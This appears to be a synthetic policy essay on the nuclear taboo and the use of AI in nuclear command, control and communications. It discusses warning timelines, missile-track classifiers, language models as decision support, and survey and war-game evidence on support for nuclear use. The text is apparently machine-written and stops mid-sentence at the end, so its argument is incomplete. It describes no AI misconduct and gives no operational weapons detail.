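# The nuclear taboo and the governance of AI in nuclear operations

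## Nuclear command and control, and where AI enters it

The nuclear taboo is the shared belief that using nuclear weapons, especially first, is wrong in itself. No country has used one in war since 1945. Governments with nuclear weapons now have to decide how much artificial intelligence (AI) to allow in nuclear command and control. This system, which specialists often call NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that detect an attack, support a decision and transmit an order. Most of the public detail concerns the United States, where only the president can order nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support that decision.

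### Deterrence and the choice of when to fire

Those systems exist for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response the attacker would find too damaging to risk. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, stress that the threat must be credible, meaning that an adversary must believe American forces can strike back under any circumstances, including a surprise attack. This is partly why the United States spreads its weapons across silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

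First use means using nuclear weapons before an opponent has used them. The United States has never renounced it, according to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority. Retaliation comes after an opponent's weapons have gone off. Launch on warning falls between the two, with a leader firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. American planners also speak of "launch under attack", which Lewis defines in nearly the same terms in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* According to the National Security Archive, a publisher of declassified documents, radars of the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice, which made launch on warning just possible. Satellites made it more practical in the 1970s. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Carter and Reagan administrations then wrote the option into the war plans. If the warning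 is false, a leader who launches on it is using nuclear weapons first while believing the launch to be retaliation.

The pressure to fire early comes mainly from the silos. Their locations are fixed and known, so their missiles must be launched quickly or risk being destroyed. Submarines at sea are much harder to find. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs a timetable for a Russian missile attack in which American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed, and bombers follow after eight to twelve hours. A president who waits for proof may lose the silo missiles but still be able to retaliate.

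However, the weapons may survive an attack that destroys the means of commanding them. The Congressional Research Service considers damage to the command system a more important concern than damage to the weapons. Airborne command posts are meant to address this risk, but Cortino and Murphy report that experts frequently doubt whether the communications would survive. Defenders of prompt launch also argue that having both a fast and a slow option strengthens deterrence. They say a president would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, but this assumes that the president has time to notice the ambiguity.

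### From a warning to an order

Blair gives the following times for missiles flying from Russia. They are one analyst's estimates.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the hot plume of the rocket |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If it is medium or high, officers alert the president and dial in advisers |
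| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity; the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–22 | Crews check the codes and unlock their weapons |
| 22–27 | The silo missiles fire |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

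The satellite data go simultaneously to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command; Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces; and the Pentagon's command centre. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, describes warning crews' duties under a 2011 instruction that newer rules may have replaced. Crews must detect a launch against background noise such as an aurora or the glare of the sun, determine whether it threatens American interests, and notify the command centres. The instruction states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Crews can only raise or lower it by changing the system's sensitivity. A more sensitive setting lowers the risk of missing a real attack but raises the risk of a false alarm. For short-range missiles on a battlefield, commanders knowingly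 accept more false reports in return for speed, but strategic warning has to be unambiguous.

The main protection against a false alarm is a second sensor that works on a different principle. According to the Congressional Research Service, this is officially called "dual phenomenology" and usually pairs infrared satellites with radar. Sunlight that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor should not affect radar. But radar can't detect a missile until it comes within range, roughly ten minutes into the flight, and by then, in Blair's account, the president has already heard the strike options. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) warns that a president might order a launch before any radar data arrives.

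Her account rests partly on interviews with former officials, including General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command. It describes an emergency conference that begins with advisers trying to confirm what is happening and adds more senior people as it goes, though in a massive surprise attack officers would bring in the president immediately. It becomes a decision conference when the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes. The options come from a book of prepared plans. Planners can improvise a small strike fairly quickly, but not one of hundreds of weapons. The president needs nobody's agreement to order a strike, and may also choose to do nothing. If he gives an order, he reads a code from a card to show who he is, and the Pentagon sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

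This leaves the president only minutes to think. Blair's figures allow about seven, the Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten, and Lewis gives "at best 2-3 minutes". Missiles from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half the usual thirty minutes, in which case the president in Blair's timeline would still be deliberating when they hit. These estimates apply only to this scenario. A war that grew out of a regional conflict would probably give more warning, and a president who raised first use himself would face no incoming missiles. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that in such a case he would have started by asking questions.

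### Always and never

The American system has a standing requirement known as "always/never". As Cortino and Murphy put it, crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority.

The two halves conflict because features that serve one tend to weaken the other. Locked safes, authentication codes and two-officer crews guard against a rogue launch, but each is also one more thing that can fail when a genuine order arrives over a damaged network. Backups help a genuine order get through but weaken the safeguards against a wrongful launch. Five crews of two officers control fifty silo missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch them, so six officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch, as Knight-Boyle points out. An aircraft can also launch them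 if the underground launch centres are out of action. Extra routes can also carry a mistaken order. Blair writes that he knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

Even a perfect record on both halves would not rule out a launch based on a false alarm. If a president, misled by such an alarm, gives an order in the proper form, "never", as worded, does not forbid the launch, because it is authorised and not accidental. The codes confirm who is giving the order but not whether the missiles on the screen exist. Knight-Boyle judges the safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launch to be strong, and says that preventing use through miscalculation depends on people. Software that shapes the warning or the briefing affects their decisions before any of the locks apply.

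### Rules, classifiers and language models

The word "AI" covers programs so different that a sound claim about one may be false of another. The oldest kind is rule-based automation, which follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023) traces it back to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of missile targeting, launch logistics and radar warning. Such programs handle predictable inputs well but complex or uncertain ones badly, so they suit routine data handling. In the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, for example, the warning network sends the same report over a fast link and over a slower, hardier one, and a processor at the receiving end deletes the duplicate, following a rule that an engineer can read and test.

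In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples, and the program adjusts itself until it sorts them correctly. For missile warning, the examples would be sensor tracks, and the program would label each one "missile" or "not a missile". Such a classifier would sit between the satellite and the duty crew, in the first four minutes of Blair's timetable, and could check radar tracks later. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing one for the US Space Force in 2024. The classifier uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Agahi also sees a use for software that compares a suspicious heat signature with those of earlier launches, or that detects a malfunctioning sensor. Deep learning, the dominant method, passes data through many layers of artificial neurons. The drawback is that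 even specialists struggle to work out why it produced a given output, as Saltini stresses. An officer who doubts a label may therefore be unable to check the reasons for it.

Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them produce fluent prose. They are of little use at the sensor. They are more likely to be used later, to summarise intelligence for the emergency conference, set out the options and help planners draft a new strike. Software that gathers, ranks or summarises information for a person who decides is called decision support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* identifies decision support, strategic warning and adaptive targeting (the drafting of new strikes in a crisis) as subsystems to examine for AI. In 2023, Saltini considered language models an exceptional risk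 in this setting because they can produce false statements that sound completely confident. The models have improved a great deal since then, but a reader still cannot tell from a good summary what it left out.

The best argument for using AI in nuclear command and control is that it could give the decision-maker more time. In a debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* covered in January 2025, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that faster pattern recognition would "expand the decision space" for the human decision-maker. By Blair's timetable, the first assessment takes about three minutes, so speeding it up could save no more than that, and radar still couldn't detect a missile until it came within range. Even so, three more minutes would double the time the president has in Lewis's account.

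Paul Scharre, who took the other side, asked what data anyone could train such a system on, since there has been no nuclear war to learn from. The objection seems weaker for a classifier than for an adviser. A classifier can be trained on real heat signatures and flight paths from past missile launches. An adviser would have to help a president judge whether particular launches, in the middle of a particular crisis, amount to an attack, and nobody has a stock of examples for that question.

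### What is in use, and what is only planned

Published accounts can look contradictory on whether AI is already part of nuclear operations, mostly because they use the term "AI" differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), which includes older automation, describes automation and AI as having been integral to these operations for decades. Breaking Defense, referring to newer models, described nuclear command and control as the one area still off-limits to the military's experiments with AI.

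Public sources from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI has a limited role in US nuclear operations. Agahi describes warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what they report. Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI for nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some progress continued in the cybersecurity of NC3. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human "in the loop". His remark is a statement of intent, like the broader promises states have made about human control.

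Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, announced that it would develop software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. There will be many opportunities to introduce AI, since the Congressional Budget Office, as cited by the Congressional Research Service, expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034.

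Agahi does not report whether Northrop Grumman's classifier ever entered service. Public sources do not establish whether any state has put a language model into its nuclear chain. Saltini observed that the debate over generative AI in defence did not mention nuclear weapons, but cautioned that this was not evidence either way. Her survey found official British, French and Chinese interest in AI for decision support, and Russian specialists who said AI was already being used to guard sites and patrol routes and to manage daily operations. The survey is three years old, and secrecy about the algorithms limited it from the start.

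AI could also influence a nuclear decision without being installed in a nuclear system. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis in its 2026 operations in Iran. Similar intelligence affects whether officers believe a missile warning. Knight-Boyle lists supporting intelligence, along with an existing crisis, among the factors that make a call to the president likely. Participants in the emergency conference might therefore have an AI-written assessment of an adversary's intentions when it begins.

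## What the nuclear taboo is and how strong it is

The safeguards in the American launch system establish who is giving an order, not whether the president has a good reason for it. Yet American presidents have commanded nuclear weapons for eighty years, including during wars against countries that had none, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. Political scientists disagree about why. Nina Tannenwald, who made the nuclear taboo a subject of research, argues that a moral prohibition explains part of this restraint. Her critics think fear and calculation could explain it just as well, and they have collected much survey evidence over the past fifteen years.

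### Tannenwald's definition

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the taboo as a "de facto prohibition" against the first use of nuclear weapons. She distinguishes the belief that first use is wrong from the fact that nobody has acted against it. Eighty years without a nuclear strike therefore do not prove that a taboo exists, because leaders may have held back for other reasons. If a strike did occur and the rest of the world reacted with horror, it would not prove that there had never been a taboo.

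Tannenwald calls the rule against using nuclear weapons a taboo, not just a moral belief, because people associate nuclear use with danger and expect something terrible to follow if anyone breaks the rule. They also see a bright line between use and non-use, so they believe even a very small strike would put everyone in a new and unpredictable world. In its most developed form, the taboo has a quality she calls "taken-for-grantedness", meaning that a leader doesn't even consider using nuclear weapons.

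The comparison with other taboos is imperfect, as Tannenwald admits. Hindus who observe the taboo on beef don't stockpile it, whereas nuclear-armed states own the weapons and prepare to use them. The taboo, if it exists, is stricter than the law, which leaves room for some nuclear use. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that nuclear use would generally be unlawful, but could not reach a definite conclusion about use by a state whose survival was at stake. A treaty in force since 2021 bans nuclear weapons altogether, including threats to use them, but binds only the countries that have joined, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* points out. Tannenwald notes that a strike on warships at sea, or on troops in an isolated place, would not necessarily violate the laws of war.

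The taboo is also stricter than the moral principles behind it. Tannenwald traces it to the ideas that killing noncombatants and causing excessive destruction are wrong, but a small warhead exploded over an empty desert might do neither. She explains this gap by a historical contest between two views of nuclear weapons. One was that technology is morally neutral and only its use matters. The other was that the weapons themselves are off limits, whatever their size or target, and in her account this view won. The main dispute in the later experiments is whether it did.

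### How the taboo arose

There was little sign of a taboo in 1945. About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. The US Air Force regarded the bomb as an additional weapon for the city bombing it already practised. Poison gas offered a different precedent, since armies had used it in the First World War and largely refrained in the Second. A group of atomic scientists had suggested in June 1945 that public opinion might one day rule out the atomic bomb in the same way. American officials feared this comparison once reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, and Tannenwald describes a sustained War Department effort to play down the evidence.

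President Truman helped to set the bomb apart from other weapons. The day after Nagasaki he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian agency and reserved the decision to use them for the president. The president's sole authority, which now worries many critics of the launch system, began partly as a way of treating nuclear weapons differently from ordinary ones. But Truman also set the United States on course for an enormous nuclear build-up.

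Tannenwald identifies four pathways by which a taboo grew out of these beginnings. Leaders such as Truman acted on their own moral discomfort. Citizens' movements pressured governments, starting in earnest in the 1950s. A petition to ban the bomb, launched in Stockholm in 1950, quickly collected 500 million signatures. States also used moral arguments against each other. A communist-led organisation had started the Stockholm petition, and the Soviet Union kept proposing a ban on nuclear use while it built its own arsenal, because a stigma would hurt the Americans more. Finally, each year without a nuclear strike made a strike seem less normal, and the habit of non-use gradually became an obligation.

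The United Nations became a permanent forum for these pressures. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the General Assembly called for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission adopted a definition of "weapons of mass destruction" that grouped atomic weapons with lethal chemical and biological weapons and separated them from conventional ones.

The American government resisted the taboo for years. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's most senior military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. The Eisenhower administration promoted a rival norm of selective use. In Tannenwald's account, the taboo prevailed only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. She considers this history her best evidence against the idea that powerful states create the norms that suit them, because the United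 States was the most powerful state and did not want the taboo.

This is a good argument about where the stigma came from, but it is less decisive about why presidents did not use nuclear weapons. A government could oppose a ban to keep its threats believable and still see no advantage in carrying them out. Tannenwald's claim that the taboo restrained particular leaders therefore depends on the records of their decisions, and other explanations also fit many of those records.

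### Three rival explanations and a hard case

The most familiar rival explanation is deterrence, the idea that leaders do not use nuclear weapons because they fear nuclear retaliation. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of research on non-use, argue that this explanation combines two factors that can vary independently: how much damage retaliation would do, and how credible the threat is, meaning how likely the opponent is to retaliate. Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation threatened annihilation, for example, but critics doubted that any president would carry it out over a minor attack and invite the destruction of his own country.

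T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers the term "tradition of non-use". *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his argument that leaders worry about their reputation, partly because they expect the public to disapprove, and that repeated restraint becomes a practice. Leaders may also fear setting a precedent that makes it easier for other countries to use nuclear weapons, perhaps against their own. Both concerns are self-interested, so a leader can act on them without believing that nuclear use is wrong.

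Another possibility is that the real moral rule is the older one against killing civilians, which is not specific to nuclear weapons. Most imaginable nuclear strikes would kill a great many civilians.

All of these explanations give a state reason not to launch a nuclear attack on Moscow or Beijing, so that case can't show which is right. They differ in a harder case. Suppose a nuclear-armed state is fighting a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, and a small, accurate warhead would destroy a buried command post in an empty desert more reliably than any conventional bomb.

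| Explanation | What holds a leader back | Prediction for the desert strike |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fear of nuclear retaliation | Strikes if the weapon works better |
| Tradition of non-use | Harm to reputation, and a dangerous precedent | Holds back unless the military gain outweighs these costs |
| Rule against killing civilians | The expected number of civilian deaths | Strikes, provided that fallout harms no civilians |
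| Nuclear taboo | The belief that any first use is wrong | Holds back, whatever the gain |

This case is becoming less artificial with the development of "precision" nuclear weapons, which combine a low explosive yield with accurate guidance. Goddard and Larkin argue that if cost or civilian deaths have been restraining leaders, these weapons make nuclear use more likely, since they are expected to reduce both. If the taboo has been restraining leaders, greater accuracy should make no difference. In their view, credible threats of retaliation also favour restraint, although nobody could make such a threat in the desert case.

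Paul's explanation and Tannenwald's are the hardest to tell apart. During the Korean War, many members of the Eisenhower administration believed that atomic weapons could halt the Chinese counteroffensive. As Goddard and Larkin recount Tannenwald's argument, worries about the public reaction at home and abroad held the president back. She counts this as the effect of a norm, but Paul could count it as concern for reputation. They may both be right, because Eisenhower's reputation was at risk only if other people thought that nuclear use was wrong. They still disagree about who has to hold that belief. A leader who shares it will hold back even when nobody would object, while a leader who worries only about other people's views may go ahead if he expects them to approve. This is one reason researchers began to ask the public about nuclear use.

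Goddard and Larkin add that people argue over what norms require, rather than simply carrying them into a crisis. An official who wanted to carry out the desert strike could get around the taboo by appealing to the rule against killing civilians and presenting the strike as the humane option. How well the taboo held would then depend on who took part in the discussion and how well they argued.

### What the public chooses in experiments

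*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports a survey experiment on Americans. Randomly chosen groups read different versions of a story about a strike on al-Qaeda, which had no nuclear weapons. The versions differed only in how much better a nuclear weapon would work than a conventional one, so any difference in the groups' answers was probably due to that detail.

Farley (2011) described early results in *Where is the Nuclear Taboo?*, two years before the article appeared. When nuclear and conventional attacks were equally likely to succeed, relatively few people preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear attack had a 90% chance of success and the conventional attack only 70%, a small majority preferred the nuclear one. The published article concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear use is weak and looks little like a taboo, and that willingness to use nuclear weapons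 rises sharply with their military advantage. Those who opposed a nuclear strike seemed to do so mainly because other countries might follow the example. That concern fits Paul's account of non-use as a tradition better than Tannenwald's account of it as a prohibition.

Sagan and Valentino posed a much harder moral problem in their 2017 experiment. In their scenario, Iran attacks the United States after a dispute over sanctions, and the two countries fight a ground war. The United States will eventually win, but about 20,000 more American soldiers will die. The president could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. According to Smetana and colleagues, more than half of the American respondents preferred the nuclear strike, and almost 60% said they would approve of it. Respondents could have rejected the strike because of the taboo or because of the rule against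 killing civilians, so the result is evidence against the strength of both.

The earlier Iran survey left open how much people's answers depended on the 20,000 soldiers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested this by varying the numbers of American and Iranian deaths. The researchers recruited 2,957 American adults through a paid online panel in September and October 2024, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. In most versions of the Iran story, continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 Americans, and a nuclear strike would prevent all of those deaths. Another version mentioned political tension at home instead of American deaths. The strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in half of the versions and 2 million in the other half.

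Support for the strike rose with the number of soldiers it would save. The strike that would kill 100,000 civilians had 13.8% support when no American deaths were mentioned and 50% when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth of respondents chose the strike to save only 100 soldiers, and at that level support differed little between the strike that would kill 100,000 people and the one that would kill 2 million.

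*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* treats this rise as evidence against a taboo, since an absolute prohibition should not weaken as the benefits grow. That argument holds for people whose answer depends on the benefits, and comparing the groups suggests that at least a third of Americans would reject the smaller strike when no soldiers' lives are mentioned but accept it to save 40,000. But half of the respondents still refused when the strike would save 40,000 soldiers, and across all versions about 70% chose to continue the ground war. Many of them said that killing civilians was unacceptable or that nuclear weapons were evil beyond imagination. The public seems to include some people with something like a taboo, some who would use the weapon for very little gain, and a large group in between whose answer depends on how many soldiers it would save.

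People's answers also depended on how the researchers presented the choice. In one version, the strike would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and in another, from 8,000 to zero. Both strikes would save 8,000 lives, but fewer people supported the one that left 12,000 dead. Someone who only compared lives saved with lives taken would give the same answer to both.

More troubling, support for using nuclear weapons rose when the researchers added a smaller strike as an alternative to a larger one. After making their first choice, all the respondents learned of a revised plan with two possible targets, one where a strike would kill 100,000 people and another where it would kill 2 million. Among those who had previously seen only the larger strike, total support for using nuclear weapons rose from 27.6% to 40%. Of these respondents, 169 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike,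 and one of them called it "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had previously seen only the smaller strike, total support barely changed, moving from 31.6% to 32.2%.

Presidents also choose from a menu of strike options, and planners may come to use AI to help draft it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* warns that advisers could unintentionally manipulate a leader through the options they present. Software that generated a wider range of strikes could have the same effect. A president who would refuse the only strike on offer might accept a smaller one that a program had added, even though nothing about the war had changed.

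Personal attitudes also made a large difference. The researchers counted how many of eight harsh or traditionalist views each person held, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Among Republicans, 43.5% supported the smaller strike, compared with 20.6% of Democrats, but most of the gap disappeared between people who held a similar number of these views. Women were more willing than men to use nuclear weapons whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, and less willing when it did not. The researchers infer that women cared more about protecting the troops.

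The evidence so far concerns Americans and their own government. In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, Schwartz (2024) asked people in the United States and India about nuclear strikes by various countries, reasoning that respondents might reveal a taboo more clearly when judging someone else's actions. They judged allies and partners no more harshly than their own government, and support for strikes by foreign countries ranged from 37% to 54%. Schwartz concludes that the norm is weaker than a taboo and depends partly on who breaks it. He also notes that his scenarios stressed the benefits of a strike and that none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Many respondents still declined to support a strike, which he takes as a sign of genuine aversion.

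Smetana and colleagues describe several other experiments that reduced support for nuclear strikes by changing what people had in mind. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran story but reminded people of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians, and fewer then supported destroying the city. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found a similar effect when they gave people vivid descriptions of what a nuclear explosion does. Surveys in Japan, South Korea and the United States found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, which could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons.

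Most people have never thought about whether to bomb an Iranian city and work out an answer from the information in the question, so neither the high numbers nor the low ones represent the public's real opinion. This reliance on the question is evidence against a taboo in Tannenwald's strictest sense, because people would reject an unthinkable act without being reminded of the reasons against it. It is much weaker evidence that the public would demand a nuclear strike in a real war, when images of the victims and arguments about the law would be everywhere.

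### From the public to leaders

None of these respondents will ever have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also object that the stories are "stripped of real political stakes and context". We can learn from a survey how ordinary people reason about a fictional war and whether the belief Tannenwald describes is widespread among them, but not what a president would do after months of briefings, or how the decision would look to someone who had to live with the result. Press and colleagues suggested that elites might not differ dramatically from the public, but Smetana and colleagues cite later research that found significant gaps.

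Public opinion could still matter if leaders respond to it, and Smetana and colleagues tested this. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. Each participant played the national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran attacks military bases with nerve agents after the president or prime minister has publicly threatened a nuclear response. The attack kills 4,700 troops from the participant's country and 6,100 local civilians. A nuclear strike has a high chance of destroying the remaining chemical weapons, and a conventional strike has a moderate chance. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack, and others read that 81% opposed it.

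| Participants | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public opposed | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The effect was similar in all three groups, although it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the small sample of parliamentarians. This evidence suggests that restraint could weaken if the public approved of nuclear use and strengthen if it objected, as Paul's explanation would predict.

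The first column of figures is harder to reconcile with a strong taboo. A third of the American officials would probably have advised nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons, even though four in five of their fellow citizens opposed it. These officials were policy staff whom the researchers recruited online, and few are ever likely to advise a president. The story also pushed them towards nuclear use, since the president had already made the threat and would have lost credibility by not carrying it out, but people with a strict taboo should have refused anyway.

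In a second scenario, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Participants were more willing to support a nuclear response than in the first, and public opinion influenced them less. Its effect was statistically significant only among the British government employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that other considerations matter more once someone else has broken the taboo.

This may be the most important survey result for nuclear warning. Tannenwald defined the taboo as a prohibition on first use, although Smetana and colleagues quote her as saying that it may "spill over" to retaliation. A president misled by a false alarm would think of the launch as retaliation, so the taboo would probably restrain them much less than it would against first use. None of these experiments put participants in that position. In the North Korean scenario, participants were told that the bombs had gone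 off and people had died, but a president acting on a warning would not know whether either had happened.

War games come closer to the pressure of a real decision. The players act as governments in a fictional crisis, usually in teams and over several rounds, and must deal with the consequences of each other's moves. Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War games with elite players. According to Goddard and Larkin's summary of his findings, the players worried about retaliation and about the effects of fighting an immoral war, including a reputation as warmongers. Smetana and colleagues similarly conclude from research on war games that elites often have strong views about nuclear weapons and may resist recommending their use.

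This reluctance deserves some weight, because nobody dies in a game and the players could have used the weapons freely. But colleagues were watching, and players might have held back only to avoid looking reckless. The motives Pauly found also fit more than one explanation, since fear of retaliation fits deterrence and fear of a bad reputation fits the tradition Paul describes. His study therefore supports the claim that experienced people are more cautious than survey respondents, but it does not show that the players found nuclear use unthinkable, because they considered it enough to list its drawbacks.

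### Stronger or weaker since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the nuclear threats that came with it, turned the strength of the taboo from a largely academic question into a practical one. Charli Carpenter, who runs the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, took an optimistic view in *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (Foreign Policy, August 2025). She accepts that the wider system for limiting nuclear weapons is under strain, with treaties collapsing and more countries showing an interest in the bomb, but argues that the norm against using it has held up better.

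Her evidence comes mainly from her own laboratory's surveys. The blog post *The Nuclear Taboo* reproduces a passage in which she reports that the share of Americans who think nuclear use would violate international law has stayed at 83% since 2017. Serving soldiers and veterans agree with the general public about strikes on populated areas. Their support for limits on the president grew during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The proportion who wanted nuclear use only in "extreme and limited circumstances" rose from 48% to 61%, while a steady 21% said that nobody should ever use the weapons.

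In the 2024 round of the survey, 83% of the 1,500 respondents said that it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area populated by civilians, according to UMass Amherst. This measures something narrower than the taboo, since someone who would support a nuclear strike on a desert command post could agree. The older rule against killing civilians would also lead people to give the same answer. The share has not changed since 2017, which suggests that the norm is stable rather than getting stronger.

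The June 2025 survey asked 750 veterans and active-duty personnel more detailed questions. *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, from UMass Amherst, reports that 32% overall wanted the president to keep sole authority to launch, 47% would allow nuclear use only in limited and extreme circumstances, and 21% would never allow it. (The 47% is hard to reconcile with a rise from 48% to 61% over the same two weeks, unless support dipped in between.) Among those who favoured limits, 62% would allow use only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans. About half of the sample therefore appears to reject first use, counting both this group and those who would never allow nuclear use.

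That is probably the best available estimate of how many military-trained Americans hold the belief Tannenwald describes, and it shows that the belief is far from universal. When asked in the same survey what they would do if ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, about 44% of respondents said they would comply and 42% said they would refuse. Most of the others expressed reluctance or said it would depend, for instance on whether the enemy had used nuclear weapons first.

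Carpenter's strongest evidence for an increase is that support for every kind of limit had grown since July 2024. But Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two surveys, and people who trust a particular president less will want more checks on him, whatever they think about nuclear weapons. To separate distrust of the president from a change in views about nuclear weapons, researchers would have to keep asking the same question under presidents whom respondents trusted to different degrees.

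Pessimists point to what leaders say and do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* argues that veiled threats can weaken the taboo even if the leader never means to carry them out. In November 2022, the Washington think tank CNAS judged that the chance of nuclear use was low but higher than before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and possibly higher than at any time since 1962. Chatham House's *Eighty years on from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the world should not forget* (2025) warns that misleading talk of "limited" nuclear war and a lack of public awareness have raised the danger.

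More recent events have added to these worries. In October 2025, Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing after more than three decades, according to E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* (2025). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) cites Russian allusions to nuclear use and three regional conflicts in 2025 that involved nuclear powers and threatened to escalate. The Bulletin set its symbolic clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

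Nuclear threats do not obviously damage the taboo. The World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* reports on a panel of scholars who agreed that threats are a poor measure of the taboo's strength. Lauren Sukin pointed out that the taboo concerns use, so a threat does not violate it. Rebecca Gibbons added that deterrence has always relied on threats. If these scholars are right, the danger comes from what others learn from the threats. A leader who gains something by threatening nuclear use, and suffers little for it, gives others a reason to do the same, and each repetition makes it more normal to discuss nuclear use. By Tannenwald's standard this would damage the taboo, because people would be debating whether to use nuclear weapons when they used to take non-use for granted.

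Russia's restraint in Ukraine does not show that the taboo works, because deterrence and concern for reputation could explain it without moral belief. Optimists can reply that Russia has not used a nuclear weapon even though Ukraine has none of its own. The blog post that quotes Carpenter makes this point and suggests that a limited nuclear campaign could have ended the war quickly. But Russia also had to consider how the United States and its allies would respond, and what China and India would think.

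Polls on the general mood do not settle how strong the taboo is either. In a YouGov poll from late 2025, 46% of Americans thought it likely that the United States would get into a nuclear war within ten years, but people can expect nuclear war and still find it abhorrent. In another YouGov survey, younger Americans were more supportive of pre-emptive nuclear attacks than older ones, even though about half of all respondents wanted no country to have nuclear weapons. This age gap is a possible warning sign. If those attitudes persist as people age, the taboo will weaken even if no leader attacks it.

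Pessimists argue that the taboo could fail without a slow decline first. Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How durable is the nuclear weapons taboo?*, compare the taboo with the norm against bombing cities, which governments endorsed before the Second World War and abandoned during it. They conclude that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think. They also cite George Quester's earlier prediction that a nuclear strike with little collateral damage might make people willing to see nuclear weapons as potentially ordinary.

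## From a norm against use to a norm against machine decisions

The nuclear taboo is a norm against using nuclear weapons, and it does not settle who, or what, may decide to use them. A government could leave its whole arsenal to a computer and still respect the taboo, as long as the computer never fired first. Yet people who want to keep machines out of the launch decision often appeal to the record of non-use since 1945. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control who later worked on AI policy, calls nuclear use a barrier that our species has not crossed in all that time. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he infers that a human must make the decision to cross it.

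The inference skips some steps. Written out in full, the argument would go like this:

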